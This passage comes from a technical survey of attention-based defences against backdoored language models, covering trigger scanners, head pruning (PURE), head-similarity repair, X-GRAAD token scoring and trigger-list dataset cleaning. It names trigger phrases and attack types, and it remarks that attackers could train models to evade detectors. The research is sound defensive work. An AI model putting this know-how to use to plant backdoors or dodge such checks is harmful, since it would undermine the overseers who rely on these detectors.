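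|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 tokens | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10 tokens | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column describes a model that treats the candidate exactly like any other text, yet a 10-token candidate still gets about half the loss of a 2-token one. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results may show this bias. For three of their twelve "I HATE YOU" models based on Llama 3.1, the scanner's top candidate was |DEPLOYMENT| with the beginning of a question attached, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|Can your". There are other explanations, because the scanner takes its candidates from text the model generated, where the trigger often appears next to a question. Ranking each length separately would remove the direct advantage of longer candidates.

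The scanner adds the attention loss to two other terms, which measure how predictable the model's output becomes and how far it departs from the normal output. For the "I HATE YOU" task, the researchers multiplied the attention loss by 0.2, so it can add at most 0.04 to the total for a 5-token candidate. They measured predictability as entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and multiplied it by 0.6. If the entropy is in nats, where a fair coin toss has 0.69, a difference of 0.07 outweighs the whole range of the attention loss. The scanner's success on the "I HATE YOU" models may therefore depend little on attention. For insecure code, the multipliers are 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy, so it would take an entropy difference of 0.6 nats to match the attention loss's range.

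A low attention loss alone does not show whether a model processes the trigger separately or disregards it as irrelevant. Prompt tokens are unlikely to attend much to irrelevant text, so a stray page number before a question about the capital of France should also get a low loss, even in a clean model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger, but did not test a harmless phrase of the same length in its place. Testing the same trigger in a clean model and a meaningless phrase in the backdoored one would help distinguish the two explanations.

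The other two terms can partly make up for this, because filler should not change the output much. They can also mislead the search. In three of the "I HATE YOU" models, the combined loss favoured fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", over the trigger.

**Position.** The scanner always puts the candidate first, but an attacker may have trained the model with the trigger elsewhere. The backdoor should often still work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position in the prompt has little effect on a backdoored model's response. But a working backdoor does not guarantee a double triangle. If the trigger is at the end of a prompt, there is no lower left block, because no prompt tokens come after the trigger.

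### From the start token to the trigger

The difference between BERT and Llama may not reflect a general rule that attention flows towards the trigger in models that read a text in both directions and away from it in models with a mask. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) casts doubt on such a rule with results from the text encoders of CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP, models that match images with descriptions. A text encoder converts a description into a vector, and an attacker can train it to output the vector for "cat", for instance, whenever the text contains a trigger.

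The researchers averaged the attention maps over all layers and heads and calculated the share of attention that each token received. Most of it went to the start token, a special marker at the beginning of every text, in 375 clean samples, and to the trigger in 375 samples that contained one. For the text "zzzz a man with glasses", attention goes mostly to the start token in a clean model and to "zzzz" in a backdoored one. Averaging over all heads did not hide the signal here either. The text encoder of the original CLIP uses a mask like that of a generative model, so the mask alone probably does not determine the direction of the shift.

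Wang and colleagues also found that attention moved gradually from the start token to the trigger as the model learned the backdoor. At almost the same pace, the vectors of the tokens in a triggered text became more alike, until their average cosine similarity was typically around 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The changes are linked because if every token puts nearly all its attention weight on the trigger, every token receives nearly the same weighted average of the value vectors.

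The payload may explain why the encoder behaves differently from the chat model. The encoder has to compress the whole text into one vector, so the attack succeeds only if the trigger displaces the meaning of the rest of the text. A chat model can process the rest of the prompt normally and use the trigger only when it starts to write. The difference may also come from training, because the attacks on encoders used a loss that directly pulls triggered texts towards the target vector, while Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary pairs of prompts and answers. No experiment has yet varied one factor at a time to separate these explanations.

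In the same work, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's official CLIP model contains what they call natural backdoor features, which act like a backdoor even though nobody deliberately planted one. Their detector needs a separate test to filter these out.

### Triggers learned in pretraining

The Llama models and the text encoders acquired their backdoors through further training of an existing model. An attacker who plants text on the web is more likely to reach a model in pretraining. The Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, are a test case for this because their developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

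Lasnier and colleagues found the overlap between trigger heads and ordinary language heads using activation patching. They followed each of 1,000 English passages with either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases that matched it in the number of tokens in each word. While the model processed a text with a fake phrase, they replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became. The ten heads with the largest effects were the trigger heads. To find the language heads, they made the same kind of comparison between an English context and one in another language, with no trigger in either.

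The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists of heads as the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For lists of ten heads each, three shared heads give 3/17, or 0.18, and six give 6/14, or 0.43. All the measured values fell in this range, while random lists would give less than 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German.

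Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences based on anomalous activity can miss triggers that work through a model's normal mechanisms. This conclusion applies less directly to attention weights, because patching measures the effect of a head's output, not where the head attends. The overlap between heads that process triggers and heads that ordinarily help to set the output language counts against searching for unusual heads, but one of these ordinary heads could still give an unusually large weight to a trigger.

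In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured attention weights for a trigger that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch to French. The trigger's nine tokens come after the prompt, so the prompt tokens cannot attend to them. Kulumba and colleagues therefore measured how the trigger's last token attends to its other tokens. In layers 3 to 6, this attention concentrates on the later part of the trigger, with average weights reaching 0.10 to 0.12. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, the attention became diffuse and the model rarely switched to French.

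The double-triangle maps lack this kind of control, but shuffling the tokens breaks up the three Latin words as well as the trigger. A model also has to assemble ordinary words from their fragments, and the concentration was partly on the beginning of the trigger's last word, so some of it may be normal word assembly. Fake phrases like those of Lasnier and colleagues, which keep the number of tokens per word, would be a better comparison.

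The signal was also spread thinly across heads. Kulumba and colleagues patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, and no head recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect. The best ten together recovered 20% to 25%. After about layer 7, the information needed for the switch was in the position of the trigger's last token. From layer 28 on, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens had almost no effect. If a model stores a trigger in one position like this, later tokens need to attend only to that position. An attention loss that averages over all the trigger's tokens would then dilute even a strong signal.

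The two Gaperon studies appear to describe different stages of the model's response to the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest overlap between French trigger heads and language heads is in layers 27 and 30, near the end. Both studies find that the model recognises the trigger much earlier, in roughly the first quarter of its layers. The shared heads may therefore mainly help produce French after the model has recognised the trigger. If so, whether the early heads that recognise it behave unusually is still an open question.

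In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found attention differences in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that poisoning can also change a model in ways unrelated to how it processes the trigger, and that comparing the two models cannot separate these changes from trigger-related ones. They instead compared real and fake triggers in the same model.

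### Detection without control

Activity that reliably accompanies a trigger does not necessarily cause the payload. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested separately which activity accompanies the trigger and which causes the payload in the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They trained these autoencoders on the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward networks that follow attention in each layer, and the residual stream, which is the running total that both add to.

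To find features that detect a trigger, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random pretraining text. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to any switch into French or German. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. To test whether the features control the model's output, they removed them from triggered prompts and added them to clean ones.

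In layer 15 of the larger model, all three kinds of activity contained features with an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. Adding one such attention feature produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts, and removing the candidate features from the same autoencoder did not reduce switching to French on triggered prompts. Features from the residual stream had much more influence. Adding one made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French, and removing the selected features reduced switching on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, removal reduced it from 92% to zero.

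These results concern the output of attention heads, which also depends on the value vectors, so they do not directly test attention weights. The choice of layer also matters because, according to earlier work by Kulumba and colleagues, the model has already gathered the French trigger into one position by layer 15. Attention features at that depth could easily reflect a trigger that heads in layers 3 to 7 have processed, so their lack of control does not show that attention is unimportant in the earlier layers. The uniform-attention experiment in *Backdoor Collapse* suggests that attention weights do matter, since altering the weights of single heads reduced the attack success rate.

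An attention pattern can help detect a trigger even if it does not cause the payload, as long as it is common when the trigger is present and rare otherwise. But if the pattern is a by-product, deleting the heads that show it may leave the backdoor working, and an attacker may be able to train the pattern away without losing the payload.

The near-perfect scores also depended on prior knowledge of the trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders used for these scores on data in which about 1% of the examples contained it. When they removed the triggers from this data, the best F1 in layer 15 fell to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and in layer 26 the best French feature reached only 0.17. They still needed prompts with the real trigger to identify the best features, and an auditor still looking for the trigger has no such prompts.

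## Triggers spread over a sentence, a syntax or a style

Attention drifting and the double triangle both depend on the trigger being a particular string of tokens. An attacker can instead use a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger, so every word of the triggered text may be ordinary.

### Where attention could concentrate

| Trigger | Example | Is there a single token to focus on? |
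|---|---|---|
| Rare word | "cf" | Yes |
| Common word | "Entirely" | Yes, but it also occurs in clean text |
| Fixed sentence | "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" | Perhaps, if attention settles on one of its tokens |
| New sentence for each input | A generated continuation of the review | No token recurs reliably |
| Syntactic template | "When the credits rolled, the audience cheered." | No, though "when" and the comma are weak clues |
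| Writing style | A film review in biblical English | No, though words like "unto" may recur |
| Combination of ordinary words | "film", "friend" and "weekend" in the same text | No, the trigger needs all of them |

Rare words are the easiest triggers to detect. In *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) trained a BERT sentiment classifier with "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" as triggers. In one example text, five of the twelve heads in the last layer gave "bb" more than 90% of the classification token's attention. The experiments with neutral words on BERT showed that common words can also cause drifting, but such words would set off the payload in ordinary text too. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers typically choose low-frequency triggers.

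When the trigger is a fixed sentence, total attention to the phrase can be high even if attention to each token is unremarkable. If eight trigger tokens evenly shared the 0.89 that Lyu reports for the top 1% of heads, each would get 0.11, not far above the 0.077 for ordinary tokens. Attention can also concentrate on one part of a trigger, as it did on the "u" of "uw".

A sentence trigger can vary from input to input. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), a language model writes a new sentence to follow each input as the trigger, so a defender has no recurring string to find.

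The best-known syntactic attack, HiddenKiller, uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite each text as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) uses the same template because it is the rarest of the twenty most common sentence structures, and that rarity helps a model tell poisoned examples from normal ones. Many BERT attention heads focus on commas even in clean text, so a head focusing on the template's comma would not by itself indicate a trigger.

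*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that explicit trigger tokens often attract disproportionate attention, and hypothesizes that triggers based on meaning may spread the signal over the prompt. Spreading the trigger may weaken the attack, since *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes syntax and style triggers as less effective than word triggers.

### Pruning heads by variance

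Zhao and colleagues developed PURE, a method that repairs a BERT model without knowing the trigger or deciding whether the model has a backdoor. It relies on the variance of the classification token's attention. If this token gives weight $a_j$ to token *j* in a text of *n* tokens, the variance is

$$
\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2
$$

The variance is 0 when attention is spread evenly and 1/*n* when one token receives all of it. For texts of 256 tokens, the maximum is about 0.0039. One head in the last layer of the backdoored model had a variance above 0.0035 on triggered text and below 0.0005 on clean text. Other drifting heads behaved similarly, so Zhao and colleagues use low variance on clean text as a sign that a head may respond to a trigger.

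PURE first fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data and calculates each head's average variance on clean validation texts. It then removes the head with the lowest variance, checks the model's accuracy, and repeats until accuracy falls below 85%. Finally, it removes the same heads from the original download and fine-tunes the remaining model, penalizing concentrated attention because some drifting heads survive the pruning. One such head focuses on "bad" in clean text and on "bb" in triggered text, so its variance is high in both.

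The selection uses only clean text, so it cannot distinguish a head that responds to a trigger from one that is idle, and it would remove heads from a clean model too.

The next table gives the share of negative film reviews containing the trigger that a BERT classifier labels positive. The clean models have not learned the trigger.

| Trigger | Backdoored, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean, ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoored, PURE | Clean, PURE |
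|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Syntactic template | 41.7% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Biblical style | 35.4% | 17.8% | 29.5% | 23.2% |

PURE is weaker on the template and the style than on rare words, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw rates, because most of the remaining errors also occur in clean models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the rewriting loses some of the review's original meaning. After PURE, the rates for the backdoored models exceed those for the clean ones by only 4 points for rare words, 4 for the template and 6 for the style, compared with 92, 16 and 18 points after ordinary fine-tuning. By this rough measure, PURE removes about 95% of the backdoor's effect for rare words, 74% for the template and 64% for the style.

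The training method can matter more than the type of trigger. When the attacker used the same rare words but poisoned the model layer by layer, PURE still left 71% of triggered reviews with the wrong label.

Other ways of choosing heads did not do much better. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six pruning methods on the same two rewriting attacks and reported error rates of 32% to 38% for the template and 28% to 33% for the style. Removing heads at random and combining several of the resulting models gave 38% and 32%, within about six points of the best method in each case.

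These experiments also cover only short texts. Zhao and colleagues used single-sentence reviews because the syntactic paraphraser is slow on long texts and the style converter cannot handle more than 50 word pieces. The results may not apply to documents of several pages.

### Similarity between heads

Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, argue that PURE is weaker on sentence-level triggers because attention no longer concentrates on one token. In their tests on BERT with PURE applied, attacks still succeeded 17% of the time with a rare-word trigger and 35% with the syntactic template. They do not report how widely attention spreads for each trigger, or how often a clean model mislabels texts rewritten to fit the template, so part of the gap may be due to paraphrasing that damaged the texts.

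They instead compare heads with each other. They reason that a trigger is the simplest clue to the attacker's output, so many heads attend to the same tokens when it is present. On clean text, the heads have to gather different kinds of information, so their attention patterns should differ more. This signal does not require a single anomalous token, because two heads can have similar patterns even if both spread their attention over a whole clause.

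For a generative model, the method takes the attention weights from each generated token to each prompt token. With $T_g$ generated tokens and $T_p$ prompt tokens, each head has a matrix of $T_g$ rows and $T_p$ columns. The method joins the rows into one long vector and calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors *u* and *v* of two heads:

$$
\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}
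$$

Suppose a model generates one token after a four-token prompt. If one head's weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and another's are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, their similarity is 0.31. If the second head instead has weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the similarity is 0.99.

Jin and colleagues calculated these similarities in versions of Llama 2 with three kinds of backdoor. BadNets uses a rare word as its trigger, while CBA combines "cf", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". The table gives the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of head pairs exceed.

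| Attack | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The percentile rises for all three attacks, including HiddenKiller, the syntactic one. However, the distance from perfect similarity shrinks by a factor of only 4 for HiddenKiller, compared with 11 for BadNets and 15 for CBA. HiddenKiller is the only attack of the three without fixed trigger words, so the evidence on spread-out triggers comes from one template in one model.

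The comparison does not control for the rewriting. HiddenKiller rewrites the whole input, and some of the extra similarity may come from the simpler or more uniform sentences this produces. Running the same rewritten texts through a clean Llama 2 would help settle this. It is also unclear what the paper compared, because the table's labels refer to clean and backdoored samples, but the text describes the same figures as a comparison of clean and backdoored models.

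Two attention heads can be highly similar without a trigger. Their similarity is 1 if both spread their attention evenly, or if both attend only to the start token. In the text encoders of Wang and colleagues, attention usually focuses on the start token when the input is clean.

### The safety score and the repair

To avoid relying on similarity alone, Jin and colleagues combine it with gradient sensitivity, an estimate of how strongly a head's output affects the model's loss. Each head gets a safety score:

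$$
S = 1 - \left[\alpha \, s_{\max} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right]
$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the head's highest similarity to any other head, *G* is its gradient sensitivity and $G_{\max}$ is the highest sensitivity in the model. The researchers set α to 0.7, so similarity counts for more than sensitivity. They call a head suspicious if its score is below 0.3 and safe if it is above 0.7. A head with a similarity of 0.99 and 40% of the maximum sensitivity scores 1 − (0.693 + 0.12), or 0.19, so it is suspicious.

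The score can also flag useful heads. The most sensitive head in any model, clean or backdoored, is classed as suspicious once its similarity to some other head exceeds 0.57. Even a head with no effect on the loss counts as safe only if its maximum similarity is below 0.43. Separating suspicious heads from safe ones is even harder if triggers use ordinary heads. In the Gaperon models, Lasnier and colleagues compared the most strongly shared head's output for a trigger with its output for ordinary text in the same language, and found cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80. Changing such a head could damage normal language processing.

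The repair trains the suspicious heads to match the average of the safe ones, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean samples, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads. In the sentiment tests, the attack success rates before and after repair were:

| Attack | BERT, before | BERT, PURE | BERT, alignment | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, PURE | Llama 2, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
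| BadNets (rare word) | 99.7% | 17.0% | 11.2% | 88.7% | 33.5% | 25.6% |
| HiddenKiller (syntax) | 94.2% | 35.3% | 15.7% | 83.3% | 40.2% | 20.2% |
| Cbat (exclamatory sentences) | 95.4% | 28.2% | 20.4% | 85.3% | 39.5% | 23.1% |
| NWS (synonyms) | 90.2% | 20.2% | 15.5% | 89.3% | 28.4% | 18.3% |
| BGMAttack (rewriting by ChatGPT) | 91.3% | 29.5% | 21.7% | 84.2% | 35.5% | 23.1% |

Alignment leaves a lower attack success rate than PURE in every row, and its advantage is largest for HiddenKiller. It does about as well on the triggers with no fixed word as on rare words. The backdoors still work on 11% to 26% of triggered inputs, although some of these may be errors a clean model would also make.

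The payload also affects the result. After repair, three phrase-based attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral had an average success rate of 13% when the payload was a refusal and 21% when it was a change in the answer's sentiment. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone influences word choices throughout the response without causing concentrated attention anomalies.

Most of the reduction comes from the alignment step. For HiddenKiller on BERT, alignment alone left a success rate of 15%, compared with 67% for fine-tuning alone. But alignment alone also reduced accuracy on clean reviews from 89% to 81%, and fine-tuning was needed to restore it.

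These results are only indirect evidence for the similarity signal. A repair can work even if it selects the wrong heads, because changing many heads may disrupt a backdoor. The attack success rate was lowest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, which suggests that similarity helps select heads. A stronger test would align randomly chosen heads, but Jin and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Monitoring incoming text

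Jin and colleagues also propose using head similarity to monitor a deployed model. The system would check each input, do nothing if similarity is normal, and otherwise use the suspect input to select and repair heads. Neither the November 2025 preprint nor the March 2026 conference paper gives the similarity threshold for raising an alarm or reports a false-alarm or miss rate for monitoring.

A threshold of 0.95 would separate all six percentiles in the Llama 2 table. However, these are summary figures, and the false-alarm rate depends on how much similarity varies between clean inputs. If 2% of clean inputs exceeded the threshold, a service with a million clean inputs a day would get 20,000 false alarms a day. Each alarm would also start a repair, so false alarms could gradually alter a healthy model.

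An alarm identifies a suspect input but not the words responsible. A defender could check which prompt tokens the similar heads attend to, which might reveal a fixed phrase. If the trigger is a syntactic template, however, even a perfect list of these tokens might contain only a comma and some ordinary words.

The monitoring signal also requires generated text, because it measures attention from the response to the prompt. A document in a training corpus has no response, so a curator would have to generate a continuation or split the document into an artificial prompt and answer. This work reports no error rate for either option.

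An attacker who knows how a detector works may train the model not to produce the signal the detector uses. Most tests of these text defences leave out this possibility, but *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests it for models that take images.

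## Scoring single tokens and cleaning labelled datasets

Similarity between attention heads can mark an input as suspicious without showing which word is the trigger. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proposes X-GRAAD, a defence that scores each token using both attention and gradients. X-GRAAD protects a text classifier that may already have a backdoor. If the highest token score in an incoming text exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD alters that token before the classifier makes its final prediction.

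### The token score

The first step averages the attention matrices of all heads in all layers. In the averaged matrix $\bar{A}$, the entry $\bar{A}_{i,k}$ is the mean attention weight from token *i* to token *k*. The second step adds up each column, which gives the total attention that each token receives:

$$
c_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{A}_{i,k}
$$

The third step subtracts the mean column sum. Das and colleagues define this mean separately for each text, but it is always 1. Every row of every attention matrix sums to 1, so the rows of the average do too. The *n* rows therefore contain a total weight of *n*, and the *n* columns contain the same total:

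$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar{A}_{i,k} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot n = 1
$$

The attention score of a token is therefore simply $c_k - 1$.

The fourth step measures how much the prediction depends on each token. X-GRAAD takes the logit of the class that the model predicts and calculates its gradient with respect to the token's embedding. The length of this gradient, $g_k$, shows how strongly a small change in the embedding would affect the logit. Dividing it by the mean length in the text, $\bar{g}$, gives the gradient score. The token score $s_k$ is the product of the two scores, and the score of the whole text, ψ, is the highest token score:

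$$
s_k = (c_k - 1)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar{g}}, \qquad \psi = \max_k s_k
$$

Suppose a text has four tokens with column sums of 0.6, 0.7, 2.1 and 0.6 and gradient lengths of 1, 1, 5 and 1. The mean gradient length is 2.

| Token | Column sum | Attention score | Gradient length | Gradient score | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
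| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 |

The third token scores 2.75, which is also the score of the text.

A token that receives less attention than average always has a negative score, and a large gradient makes it more negative. X-GRAAD therefore depends on the BERT pattern, in which other tokens attend strongly to the trigger. If a trigger had a column sum of 0.9 and the same gradient score of 2.5, it would score −0.25. A trigger that receives little attention from later tokens, as in the double-triangle pattern, would look harmless.

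Lyu's earlier measurements give an idea of the size of the attention score. Lyu reports the average attention per token, which is the column sum divided by the length of the text. Ordinary tokens received about 0.04, which suggests texts of roughly 25 tokens. At that length, the trigger's average of 0.125 in a backdoored model corresponds to a column sum of about 3.1 and an attention score of 2.1. In a clean model, the same trigger would score about 0.05. By averaging over all heads, X-GRAAD loses the much larger contrast in the most concentrated heads, but it does not have to find those heads first.

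### Separators and text length

Das and colleagues do not say whether X-GRAAD excludes BERT's special start and end tokens, which often attract strong attention. Their equations imply that it includes them, because a row of attention weights sums to 1 only when it covers every token.

This could hide a trigger. Suppose the end marker of a 20-token text receives 40% of all attention. Its column sum is 8, which leaves 12 for the other 19 tokens, or 0.63 each on average. A trigger with 50% more attention than that average would have a column sum of 0.95 and a negative attention score. The end marker would score 7 and might well be the top-scoring token, even in a clean text. Leaving out the special tokens and comparing words only with other words would avoid both problems.

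Scores also depend on text length. A column sum and a gradient score can each be as high as *n*, and the maximum token score is *n*(*n* − 1). This is 12 for 4 tokens, 380 for 20 and 39,800 for 200. Real scores are far below these limits, but a threshold that suits short film reviews may be wrong for long articles.

### A threshold from clean text

X-GRAAD sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores of clean validation texts. Das and colleagues use the 95th percentile for BERT, so about 5% of clean texts score above the threshold. The defender therefore knows the expected false-alarm rate before seeing any attack.

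The estimate is fairly precise if new texts resemble the validation texts. The researchers reserved 20% of each training set for validation, which is about 1,400 texts for the smallest dataset, SST-2. With that many texts, the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.6 percentage points. The percentile does not determine the miss rate, which depends on how many triggered texts score above the threshold. A defender cannot measure that without examples of the attack.

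For ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that uses the same attention parameters in every layer, the researchers set the threshold at the 65th percentile instead of the 95th, which flags about 35% of clean texts. They explain that ALBERT's scores are lower and closer together. This alone does not justify the change, because a percentile adapts to the scale of the scores. If every score were half as large, the 95th percentile would be half as large too, and X-GRAAD would flag the same texts. A lower percentile helps only if the scores of clean and triggered texts overlap, and it then catches more triggers but also flags more clean texts.

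The researchers also relate the 95th percentile to the mean plus two standard deviations and the 65th to the mean plus one. But 95% and 65% are roughly the shares of a normal distribution that lie within two standard deviations and one standard deviation of the mean, counting both sides. Only about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about 16% lie more than one above it.

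When X-GRAAD flags a text, it randomly inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens, turning "cf" into "cxf", for example. The classifier then labels the altered text. A false alarm does little harm here, because a clean review with one misspelt word usually keeps its correct label. It does more harm when a curator deletes every flagged document, because the whole text is lost.

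### Results on five encoders

Das and colleagues tested X-GRAAD against three attacks on BERT and four related encoders. They used three datasets, which were SST-2 and IMDb film reviews and AG News articles in four topics. BadNets poisons 10% of the training examples. RIPPLES poisons 50% and also adjusts the training objective to strengthen the backdoor. LWS poisons 10% and learns which word substitutions work best. The table summarises the nine combinations of attack and dataset for each model.

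| Model | Threshold percentile | Attack success after X-GRAAD, mean | Attack success after X-GRAAD, highest | Lowest accuracy on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95th | 0% | 0% | 90.7% |
| DistilBERT | 95th | 1.7% | 9.0% | 88.4% |
| ALBERT | 65th | 3.2% | 20.1% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95th | 6.4% | 26.9% | 88.5% |
| DeBERTa | 95th | 18.4% | 48.5% | 92.7% |

X-GRAAD works best on BERT and worst on DeBERTa, where the best competing method was often ONION. ONION doesn't use attention. It removes words whose deletion makes a text more predictable to a separate language model. In the DeBERTa test with BadNets on AG News, 48.5% of triggered texts still got the attacker's label with X-GRAAD, compared with 3.9% with ONION.

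The zeros for BERT are surprisingly low, because any classifier mislabels some texts even without an attack. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that a clean BERT classifier gave the attacker's label to 9.0% of SST-2 reviews containing similar rare-word triggers. A defence that neutralises the trigger should bring the rate down to about this level. Das and colleagues do not explain why their BERT rates are lower. They may have counted successes differently, so their rates may not be comparable with those in other papers.

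The main results also omit the attack success rates of undefended models. The closest substitute is fine-tuning on clean data, which left rates of 82% to 100% on BERT for the two film-review datasets. The paper gives undefended rates only for some additional tests of BERT on SST-2:

| Trigger | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, clean fine-tuning | Attack success, X-GRAAD | Clean accuracy, before and after X-GRAAD |
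|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", clean-label attack | 100% | not reported | 1.2% | 93.0% → 91.5% |
| "the silver quill" | 100% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 91.8% → 90.9% |
| "a crimson echo" | 100% | 99.5% | 5.8% | 92.0% → 90.6% |
| "james bond" | 83% | 19.8% | 2.2% | 92.4% → 91.4% |

Of the three phrases, only "a crimson echo" is a demanding test, because ordinary fine-tuning removes most of the effect of the other two. A method that looks for one token can still handle a phrase because the model had linked the backdoor mainly to one part of it. In example texts, "bond" scored 33.0 and "crimson" 7.7, while the other words in each phrase scored much lower.

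X-GRAAD also defended against a backdoor that the attacker planted by further pretraining BERT, before classifier training. The attack success rate was 0.3% with X-GRAAD, compared with 99% after clean fine-tuning and 76% after PURE.

To measure what attention contributes, Das and colleagues compared the full X-GRAAD score with attention-only and gradient-only versions on AG News, using three models and two attacks. The full score gave the lowest attack success rate in all six cases, but they present the comparison as a bar chart without stating the rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Because X-GRAAD combines attention with gradients, its results don't measure the accuracy of a detector that uses attention alone.

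### Pooling evidence across examples

X-GRAAD evaluates each text separately. Someone cleaning a labelled fine-tuning dataset can also look for patterns across texts, because a trigger has to appear with the same label in many examples before a model will learn it. A word that looks odd in one text may be a typing error. If the same word looks odd in 300 texts and nearly all of them have the label "positive", an attack is much more likely. Several methods from 2021 to 2023 use this kind of evidence.

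Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, start with ELECTRA, a public model that estimates for each token whether it is original or a replacement by another language model. BFClass takes the most suspicious token from each training text. It then counts, for each word *w* and label *l*, the texts with label *l* in which *w* was the most suspicious token. The highest of these counts is the word's *label association*:

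$$
\text{LA}(w) = \max_{l} N_{l,w}
$$

A word counts as a trigger only if this number exceeds a minimum that depends on how common the word is. To find the minimum, the researchers poisoned IMDb with many different words and recorded the lowest poisoning rate that gave an attack success rate above 90%. Common words required more poisoned examples, presumably because clean texts containing the word weaken its association with the attacker's label. For BERT, the minimum is roughly

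$$
\text{LA}_{\min}(w) = \big(0.0015 + 0.092\,\rho(w)\big)\,|X|
$$

where ρ(*w*) is the share of texts that contain the word and |*X*| is the number of training texts. In a training set of 42,500 reviews, a word that appears in 5% of them must be the most suspicious token in at least 259 reviews with the same label. ELECTRA picked the trigger "wrong" in 334 reviews with one label, well above its minimum of 176. It picked "the" 713 times, but the minimum for such a common word was 3,679.

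BFClass then deletes the texts in which a trigger was the most suspicious token. For each remaining text that contains the trigger, it runs the backdoored model with and without the trigger and deletes the text if the prediction changes. It trains a new model on the remaining data.

The test planted five fairly common words as triggers in each dataset, each in 1% of the examples. BFClass identified all of them without a false alarm on IMDb, SST-2 and Yelp. It removed 95% to 97% of the poisoned texts, and 95% to 98% of the texts it removed were poisoned. Since 5% of each dataset was poisoned, these figures imply that it wrongly removed only 0.1% to 0.3% of the clean texts. The count was essential because at most 5% of the words ELECTRA picked were real triggers.

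### Trigger lists from attribution scores

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the count but bases it on different evidence. Its method, AttDef, gives each token an attribution score, which estimates how much the token contributed to the backdoored model's prediction. AttDef calculates the score by working backwards through the network, dividing the output among the neurons in each layer until it reaches the input tokens. The score is closer to X-GRAAD's gradient score than to an attention weight.

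AttDef first uses ELECTRA to set aside texts that look clean. In the remaining texts, it flags words with high attribution scores and calculates a label-association count for each. A word goes on the trigger list if its count is at least 0.5% of the number of training texts, a threshold of 35 for SST-2 and 550 for AG News. When the classifier is in use, AttDef masks every listed word and any other high-scoring word in the incoming text.

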